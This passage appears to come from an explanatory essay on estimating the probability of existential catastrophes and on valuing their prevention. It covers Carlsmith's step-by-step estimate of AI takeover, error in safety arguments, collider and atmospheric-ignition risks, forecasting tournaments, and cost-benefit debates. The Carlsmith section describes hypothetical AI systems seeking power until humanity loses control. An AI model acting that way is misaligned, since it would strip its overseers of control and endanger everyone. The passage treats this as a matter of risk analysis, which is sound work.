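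Humanity's survival provides a much longer record. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and in 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this to estimate an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be about 1 in 10. They concluded that the true risk is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second, which is equivalent to roughly 0.1 per cent a century.

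People can only observe a history in which they survived, so they would find a clean record whether the risk had been low or they had been very lucky. Fossils help because they include species that died out. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years.

Humanity's survival record cannot put an upper bound on the risk from new technology. Genetic engineering, for example, has existed for less than 0.03 per cent of our species' 200,000 years. Even for natural pandemics the record is an imperfect guide, since earlier humans lived in scattered groups and had neither air travel nor vaccines.

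### Chains of conditional probabilities

An analyst can also split a route into steps and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability of the whole route. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for a takeover by AI before 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan well and understand their situation (65 per cent).
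2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (40 per cent).
4. Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40 per cent).
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying the estimates gives about 5 per cent. This method lets a critic see exactly which step to dispute, but modest changes to the estimates greatly alter the result. Raising each of the first five by 10 percentage points gives 12 per cent, and lowering them by the same amount gives 1.8 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 per cent. Reviewers of his report gave totals from well under one in a million to more than three in four.

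An estimate built from a chain of steps can also be too low or too high. People usually underestimate the probability of a late step if they don't fully assume that the earlier ones have happened. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, people have failed to control it, which makes further failure more likely. But a long, vivid chain can make every step seem more plausible than it is. A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, so the total risk has to include the others.

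### When the argument itself is wrong

Some estimates come from a scientific argument that a disaster is nearly impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives only the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The disaster must happen either with A true or with A false, and never both, so:

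P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of the second multiplied by the chance of the first given the second. Applying this to each term gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance if the report is flawed. The first term, which covers the case where the report is sound, is just under one in a billion. The second, which covers the case where it is flawed, is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

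This correction matters only for very small estimates. If the report had given 10 per cent, the correction would change the total only to about 9.99 per cent. The correction also tends to raise very small estimates, because almost any other value would be higher than one in a billion.

To judge whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is reasonable, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They divide possible mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old relied on a wrong theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another was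 written for metric ones.

P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument for safety is flawed, is harder to estimate. A flaw in the argument does not create a danger, and its conclusion may still be true. The probability depends on what else people know, such as whether the disaster has a plausible mechanism and whether similar events have already occurred in nature without harm.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a flaw. If any slip counts, flaws are common but nearly all harmless. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Fatal errors are rarer, but disaster is more likely when an argument contains one. An analyst who combines the error rate for all slips with the chance of disaster given a fatal error will overestimate the risk.

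A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk of error. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total probability falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But arguments often share assumptions. If both rely on a theory that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000, however carefully people check the rest.

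The correction applies only where somebody can describe a mechanism for the catastrophe, and how much it matters depends on how credible that mechanism is. Without this limit, the reasoning could condemn anything. In Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Ronald Bailey describes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano protesting at a 2008 conference that he could apply a 1 in 1,000 chance of error "to everything". Ord replied that he meant it only for experiments that threaten humanity's existence. The paper answers the objection better with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world, but no known mechanism makes dropping the pencil more dangerous than holding on to it, so the two possibilities cancel out.

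Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the 10 per cent chance that they are right raises the combined estimate to about one in ten million.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons why this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the full argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. They calculated that burning air would always lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. But they wrote that more work was highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental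 basis.

The report gave no probability. The number most often cited for the episode, three in a million, comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck about the physicist Arthur Compton. She described it as the highest risk he would have accepted, but people have since repeated it as if it were an estimate.

A careful person in 1945 might have used the formula to estimate the risk of ignition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the argument had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that a flaw would have left a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignition. The risk would have been 1 in 100,000. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so the expected loss would have been about 23,000 deaths.

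Bomb designers did make a serious error of this kind nine years later. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The theory was sound and the designers knew the stakes were high, but they still built the wrong model.

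### Particle colliders

Particle colliders smash tiny pieces of matter together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in New York State in 2000, some people feared it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars.

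In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues quantified this, estimating the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument behind this estimate. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The argument did have a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would always find their own planet intact, even in a universe where such disasters were common. They corrected for this by considering when the Earth formed. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that the risk was less than one in a trillion a year. Fixing the flaw lowered the estimate, which illustrates why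 P(X|not A) can be small.

Other published figures look very different. *Agencies and Science Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that the laboratory started the collider after some modelling put the chance of creating a dangerous particle at no more than 1 in 10,000. This does not contradict Dar's result, because both are upper bounds. That modelling could not rule out a risk as high as 1 in 10,000, but it did not show that the risk was that high.

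At the more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main fear was that collisions might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Steven Giddings and Mangano answered it in 2008 with several arguments, each of which still applies if the one before it fails. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they lasted, they would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped any made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. Third, if they lasted and were neutral, dense stars would have trapped them, and any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can see are very old.

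Ord and colleagues praise this structure but think it insufficient. They argue that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They think nobody has justified a figure that low.

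Wilson writes that Ord put the risk of a disaster at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and cites *Probing the Improbable*. The 2008 preprint does not contain this estimate, and Oxford's summary of the journal version, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), states only that the risks are larger than the official estimates. The range comes from a correction to Bailey's article in Reason, whose headline had misreported Ord's 1 in 1,000 chance of a flawed theory as a 1 in 1,000 chance of doomsday. Ord then gave Bailey the range as his overall estimate. Wilson is right to attribute the range to Ord, but it was Ord's personal judgement and not a result of the paper.

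The upper end of that range is hard to defend. If the safety argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, a total risk of 1 in 10,000 would require a flaw to leave a 10 per cent chance of disaster. That is far too high, because a black hole would have to form, fail to evaporate and grow quickly, even though the same process has not destroyed the stars. The lower end requires a chance of only 1 in 1,000, which is more plausible but still a guess. The collider has since run for years without harm, which is evidence against a large risk but not enough to tell a risk of one in a million from no risk.

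Wilson also quotes Martin Rees as putting the risk at 1 in 50 million. The Environmental Forum's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* (2020) repeats a calculation that this is equivalent to 134 expected deaths. Dar's upper bound for the earlier collider is also 1 in 50 million over ten years, so the figure may be that bound reused as an estimate for a different machine.

### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

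No comparable body of physics exists for AI or engineered pandemics, so most published probabilities come from asking people. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

The survey shows that many people in the field take the danger seriously. But knowing how to build an AI system does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society, and the survey's numbers are not very coherent. Researchers who answered a narrower question, about catastrophe caused by an inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. That is higher than the median for the broader question, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The wording also affected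 predictions of progress. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the chance that they could fully automate every occupation did not reach even until 2116.

Forecasting tournaments are meant to correct for this by including people with a record of accurate predictions. The best known on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported on in 2023. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests about world events. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. They could win money for accuracy on short-term questions, for persuasive explanations,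 and for predicting other participants' forecasts of events too distant to score.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. In the last column, the figures for AI and engineered pathogens come from specialists in those subjects.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
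| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The groups' estimates differ by a factor of about two for catastrophe in general, but by a factor of 100 for extinction from an engineered pathogen. Months of argument hardly brought them closer. The institute then ran a smaller project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' stayed close to 0.1 per cent. Well-informed people who still disagree by a factor of more than 100 after exchanging evidence for that long probably differ in their basic assumptions about how the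 world works.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to distrust low estimates of AI risk that depended on slow progress. But the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about extinction, so the experts' smaller error does not show that they were right about the danger.

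In 2025 the institute published a more specific study on biology, in which 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI model matched a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, those rates come to about 3 and 14 per cent. Most of the experts did not expect AI to pass the test until after 2030 but, judging by test results, a model had already done so by 2025. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA would bring the risk back down to 0.4 per cent.

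These forecasts are useful because they link a risk to something measurable and to particular remedies. But 100,000 deaths is a hundredth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe, and the later trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a written test may be a poor indicator of danger.

### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on such figures at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or by deducing it from a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for extinction by AI. That leaves subjective judgement, which they consider no more than a guess with a number attached. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and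 a guess does not meet that requirement.

They add that a good record on ordinary questions does not show that someone can judge very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to events that happen 1 time in 100. After 300 such forecasts, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that none of the events had happened, hiding the error. Few forecasters have made that many scorable predictions about rare events, and nobody can score a prediction of extinction in time to learn from it.

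This is a strong case against treating a median of 3 per cent as a measurement, but a weaker one for leaving probability out altogether. A government that does nothing because it has no reliable figure is still acting as if the risk were too small to matter. Chappell (2024), in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)*, argues that rough estimates are better than none, because people who refuse to give a number often end up counting some interests as zero without defending that choice. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid part of this problem by recommending policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. That works well for undemanding measures such as reporting accidents, but a more demanding measure such as halting a line of research may be worthwhile only if the risk is above some level, and then somebody has to judge whether it is.

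A range may express the evidence better than a single number. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* discusses the philosopher Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. Nobody has a good basis for saying how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and many philosophers would accept an answer such as "10 to 80 per cent".

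Elga objects that ranges give poor guidance for action. Suppose someone offers two bets in a row. The first pays $15 if the next object is not toothpaste and costs $10 if it is. The second pays $15 if the object is toothpaste and costs $10 if it is not. A person with that range could reasonably refuse each bet, since each loses money on average at one end of the range, even though taking both guarantees a $5 profit. A range is an honest way to report ignorance, but a government that uses one still needs a rule for choosing when the best option differs across the range.

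### Asserting a "nontrivial" probability

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different complaint, that people assert probabilities without enough evidence. His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, the idea that existential risk is very high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Arguments that reducing today's risk has enormous value often depend on this hypothesis, because saving humanity this century achieves much less if something else is likely to destroy it in the next.

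Thorstad called the case for the hypothesis inconclusive. Richard Chappell replied in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that the case does not need to be conclusive, and that the hypothesis does not even need to be probable. A model in which a vast amount is at stake can account for most of the expected value even if it deserves only 1 per cent credence and a model in which little is at stake deserves 99 per cent.

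In December 2025 Thorstad called this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He pointed out that anyone can invent a hypothesis with huge stakes, such as that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Most such hypotheses must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several strong claims. It holds that risk this century is as high as 10 or 20 per cent, that it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad thinks that giving this combination a probability of 1 per cent needs an extended argument, and that without one the default should be negligible.

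Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. The 1 per cent was an illustration, and his point was that showing that a hypothesis is "probably false" does not show that little is at stake. He also denied that the sceptic's starting point should be the default, since reasonable people disagree, before they see any argument, about which claims are implausible. In *Rule high stakes in, not out* he accepts that other large stakes might outweigh or cancel those first considered.

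Suppose a policy saves 1,000 lives if the modest model is right and a trillion if the ambitious one is. With 1 per cent credence in the ambitious model, that model contributes 10 billion expected lives saved, and the modest model hardly matters. If the credence is one in a trillion, the ambitious model contributes only one expected life, and nearly all the expected benefit comes from the modest model. Chappell is right that "probably false" does not settle the question. But the answer depends almost entirely on the credence in the ambitious model, which neither his argument nor the arithmetic provides, so Thorstad is right to ask for evidence for it. Thorstad's default of a negligible probability needs evidence too, because "negligible" here has to mean something like one in a trillion, which is a very confident claim about the future. Whether a probability that small should count at all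 is a separate question about how to make decisions.

### Rules for reporting an estimate

Many of the confusions above came from the way people reported a number, and an analyst can avoid them by following a few rules.

1. Define the event and the period. "A 3 per cent risk from AI" could refer to extinction or to a tenth of humanity dying, in a year or by 2100.
2. State whether the number is a best estimate, an upper bound or a limit on acceptable risk. Compton's three in a million shows how easily people confuse them.
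3. Say whose judgement it is and how they reached it. For a survey, give the wording, how the organisers chose the participants, and the spread of answers as well as the median.
4. Show each step of a chain separately, and mark which steps have data behind them and which are guesses.
5. Give a range, and show whether the recommended policy would change from one end of it to the other. If it would not, a more precise estimate is not needed.
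6. For a very small number, add an estimate of the chance that the argument is wrong. Ask a separate team to attack the argument and another to repeat the calculation without seeing the first result.
7. Where the method also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, compare those predictions with what has happened.
8. Name the evidence that would raise or lower the estimate, and revise it when that evidence arrives.

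## Putting a value on the loss

Once a government has an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, it has to decide how much to spend on making it less likely. People who want more spending often conflate two arguments. The argument from present lives is based only on the lives of people alive now, and relies on the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety. The argument from future generations also includes everyone who might live if humanity survives. It produces far larger numbers but depends on several additional premises.

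### The argument from present lives

Cost-benefit analysis compares a measure's cost with the money value of the harm it should prevent. For deaths, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Economists study spending on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, study the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, or ask people what they would pay. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), and the department adjusts it for changes in prices and incomes.

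Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 340 million people in the United States, and that a programme would cut its probability by 1 in 10,000. Then:

deaths prevented on average = 340,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 34,000

value = 34,000 × $14.2 million = about $483 billion

A programme that did this for $100 billion would be worth almost five times its cost. One that cost $600 billion would fail the test, even though it would have a small chance of saving the whole country. If the government pays now and the benefit arrives in ten years, analysts discount the benefit, reducing it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3 per cent a year the $483 billion falls to about $359 billion, and at 7 per cent to about $245 billion.

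The value of a life is disputed. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling its figure for children. The economist Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the agency's approach (quoted in Federal Register, 2026). But official American figures for adults mostly differ by no more than a factor of two or three, whereas estimates of the probability of a catastrophe can differ by a factor of 100.

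### Posner's calculation for a collider

The American judge Richard Posner applied this method to the end of the world in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). One of his cases was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which some feared might create strange matter. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), Posner doubled the world population of 6 billion to allow for future lives and valued each life at $50,000, for a total loss of $600 trillion. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, so the expected loss was $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the collider's ten-year life after discounting at 3 per cent. He estimated that the collider was worth $400 million more than it cost before counting this risk, so subtracting the expected loss left a net loss of $100 million.

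Almost every number in this calculation could change the answer. The 1 in 10 million was a rough midpoint between two upper bounds, not an estimate of the risk. Parson shows that a bound of 1 in 500 million a year would reduce the expected loss to $10 million, which would make the collider worth building. Tegmark and Bostrom's later bound of 1 in a trillion a year would reduce it to $600 a year. The benefit was also uncertain. Posner assumed $250 million a year but suspected that the true value might be close to zero.

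The strangest figure is the $50,000 value of a life. Posner accepted the usual few million dollars for ordinary risks, but cut it about a hundredfold for any risk below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small chances. *The End of the World As We Know It?*, Hemel's review for Harvard's student newspaper, says this seems intuitive. Parson rightly rejects it. Someone who values a life at $5 million would pay only 50 cents to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of death, so the calculation already accounts for the small risk. Posner's cut would reduce the payment to half a cent. With a conventional value of a life, his expected loss would be 40 to 100 times larger, or $20 billion to $50 billion.

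The Harvard physicists whom Hemel consulted thought the risk was effectively zero, in which case the value of a life makes no difference. The example shows how little cost-benefit analysis can settle when the probability is so uncertain. It works better for asteroids, because astronomers can count them. Posner divided the yearly spending on a danger by the loss it would cause, which gives the probability at which that spending would roughly match the expected loss:

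implied yearly probability = yearly spending ÷ loss

The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million per life. The spending would match the expected loss only if the yearly chance of such an impact were roughly 1 in 800 million, but the actual chance was about 1 in 250,000. For bioterrorism, Reason magazine reports that Posner put the loss from an attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, while the federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research. That spending would match the expected loss only if the yearly chance of such an attack were 1 in 500,000.

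Such a mismatch is a good reason to look for useful measures, but it does not show that any exist. As Parson points out, if nothing can lower the probability, the right amount to spend is zero, however large the loss. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) thought better tsunami warning and emergency systems would probably be worth their cost, while moving people away from most coasts would not.

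### Shulman and Thornley's case for more spending

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, first circulated in 2023 and gives the fullest recent version of the argument from present lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than most definitions use. From Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war), they calculate a combined risk of about 17 per cent. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 per cent in the next one. An American alive today would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

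They propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying.
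2. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore prevents at least 181,500 American deaths on average, out of 330 million people.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Transportation Department then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is more than $400 billion.

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures throughout. With the figures they consider better (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefit is over 20 times the cost. They also leave out people outside the United States, although a cut of 0.1 points would prevent about 5 million deaths globally on average.

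The 0.1-point figure has the least support. Nobody has measured how much any of these interventions lowers the risk, least of all for AI. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and on Ord's estimates it is, because the programme would have to remove only about a twentieth of the risk. But if the risk this decade were only 0.1 per cent, the programme would have to remove more than 60 per cent of it to break even on their cautious figures. The superforecasters' 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 suggests that a risk this low is quite possible.

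The result also depends on using regulators' value of a life. Health economists often value years of healthy life instead. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a figure American analysts often cite but nobody has updated since the 1990s, the whole programme would fail a cost-benefit test on the cautious assumptions, though its cheapest parts might still pass.

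Their case for preparing against pandemics is much stronger because it doesn't depend on a catastrophe of this scale or on any forecast of an unprecedented event. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the yearly chance is about 1 per cent. Cutting that chance to 0.8 per cent would be worth 0.2 per cent of $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, and Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures cost less than that.

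If such spending passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, one reason governments have not already spent the money may be that nobody applies the test. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs checks the costs and benefits of major rules that agencies propose. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) observes that the office does not review an agency's choice of what to work on, so a decision to do nothing about a catastrophic risk gets no cost-benefit analysis.

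This reasoning has a limit. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one alone would be worth the cost. Large programmes make people poorer, so each further expense hurts more. If ten programmes each cost 8 per cent of national income, any one might be worthwhile, but paying for all ten would leave people too little to live on. Shulman and Thornley's programme is too small for this to matter much, since its cost of $40 billion a year is less than 0.2 per cent of the American economy.

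### The argument from future generations

None of these calculations gives much weight to the people who would never be born. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, starts with them. He supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it at a time. With lives of about 100 years:

1,000,000,000 years × 1,000,000,000 people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

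That is 10¹⁶, or ten thousand trillion, people, more than a million times the number alive today. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative. If people settle other star systems, or if minds can run on computers, his estimates are so much larger that 10¹⁶ is negligible by comparison.

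This leads him to a rule of thumb called "maxipok". Someone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He doesn't treat the rule as absolute, since people have other moral aims, but he concludes that reducing existential risk should usually come before other ways of doing good, because nothing else could affect as many lives.

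The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on these premises:

1. A life counts equally whenever it occurs, so there is no discounting for time.
2. Creating a good life has value, as saving one does.
3. The future will be long and, on the whole, good.
4. After the present danger, the risk of extinction stays low enough for that future to happen.

Maxipok also requires that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve the far future. Each of these claims has serious critics.

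### Discounting

Discounting at the rates governments use removes nearly all the value of the far future. At 3 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. If the population never changed, the next billion years would be worth only about as much as 33 undiscounted years. Even at 0.5 per cent, they would be worth only about 200.

Whether this refutes Bostrom depends on the reason for discounting. Economists discount money partly because it can earn interest and because people will probably be richer later, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Neither reason makes a future person's life less valuable. A third reason is pure time preference, giving less weight to a benefit just because it comes later. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and many philosophers agree, because it makes a person's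 importance depend on their date of birth.

The best objection to a zero discount rate is that it demands too much of people alive today. If billions of future generations count as much as the present one, people today could have a duty to give up nearly everything for a tiny but lasting improvement. This is a good reason to limit what morality demands of the present generation, but a weaker reason to treat a death in the year 2526 as almost harmless. Similarly, people can believe that strangers' lives are as valuable as their own children's and still deny that they must spend as much on strangers.

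A fourth reason to discount is that humanity may not survive to enjoy the benefit. The British government's 2006 Stern Review of climate economics used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year for this. That rate amounts to about a 10 per cent chance of extinction each century, and makes the future worth roughly 1,000 years instead of a billion. Someone who rejects pure time preference still has to discount for the chance of extinction, by an amount that depends on how high that risk is in later years.

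### Whether creating lives has value

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. If he is right, extinction is terrible for the 8 billion people it kills, but it does no harm to people who never exist, so the 10¹⁶ possible future lives do not count towards the loss.

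This view is attractive because most people do not think a couple wrongs anyone by not having children. It also avoids what Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. That conclusion is very hard to avoid under a theory that simply adds up well-being.

But neutrality has its own problems. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a fairly good life, or the same child with a very good life. If adding the child makes the world neither better nor worse in either case, then each life is exactly as good as no child, so the two lives are equally good. Yet the very good life is better for the child. The philosopher John Broome used this kind of case to argue that neutrality is inconsistent. Its defenders can answer that "neutral" means the options are not precisely comparable,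 not that they are equal. Nearly everyone also believes it would be wrong to create a child who will only suffer, and defenders must explain why that is so if a child's future happiness is no reason to create it.

Bostrom's critics gain little by discounting future lives only partly. If creating a life is worth only 1 per cent as much as saving one, the loss is still equivalent to 10¹⁴ deaths. The number falls to an ordinary size only if future lives are given no weight or their total value is capped.

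Shulman and Thornley cite a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which the framing of the question strongly affected the answers. Without any prompt, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to assume a future much better than the present. Many people seem to care about the far future once they think about it, especially when they can assume that it will be good.

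That assumption is hard to check. If humanity lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would fall to 10¹³, which is still an enormous number. The quality of those lives matters more, because in a future of mass suffering or permanent oppression, a larger population would make things worse. Living standards have improved greatly in the past two centuries, but that is very little evidence about how people would live over a million years.

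### Thorstad on continuing risk

David Thorstad's objection grants Bostrom's ethics and challenges his expectation that humanity will last. He made it in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, every century. Adding up the chances of surviving one century, two centuries, three and so on gives:

expected number of centuries survived = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r

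If *r* is 20 per cent, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. If people remove all of this century's risk but leave later centuries as dangerous as before, humanity is certain to survive this century and can then expect four more, for a total of five. If *r* is 0.1 per cent, the same change raises the expected number from 999 to 1,000. In both cases, removing all of this century's risk adds one century, and cutting it by a tenth adds a tenth of a century.

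If a billion people live 100 years each, as Bostrom assumes, an extra tenth of a century is worth 100 million lives. That is well worth having, but Bostrom's method would value the same cut in risk, from 20 to 18 per cent, at 2 × 10¹⁴ lives, which is 2 million times more. To expect a billion years, or 10 million centuries, humanity would need to bring the risk down to about 1 in 10 million a century and keep it there. This is a problem for people who stress how dangerous the present is, because a high risk that continues shortens the future and makes saving it less valuable.

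One reply is that the danger will pass, which is the "time of perils" hypothesis that Thorstad and Richard Chappell dispute. Even a partial decline in the danger would make a difference. If later centuries each carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, surviving this one leads to 1,000 more centuries on average, so a cut of two percentage points now is worth 20 centuries, or 20 billion lives. This is more than the present population but far less than 10¹⁴. Another reply is that good institutions might lower the risk permanently. But if *r* fell from 20 to 18 per cent in every century, the expected number of centuries would rise only from 4 to about 4.6. The estimates are astronomical only if the later risk becomes extremely low.

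### Whether extinction is the only way to lose the future

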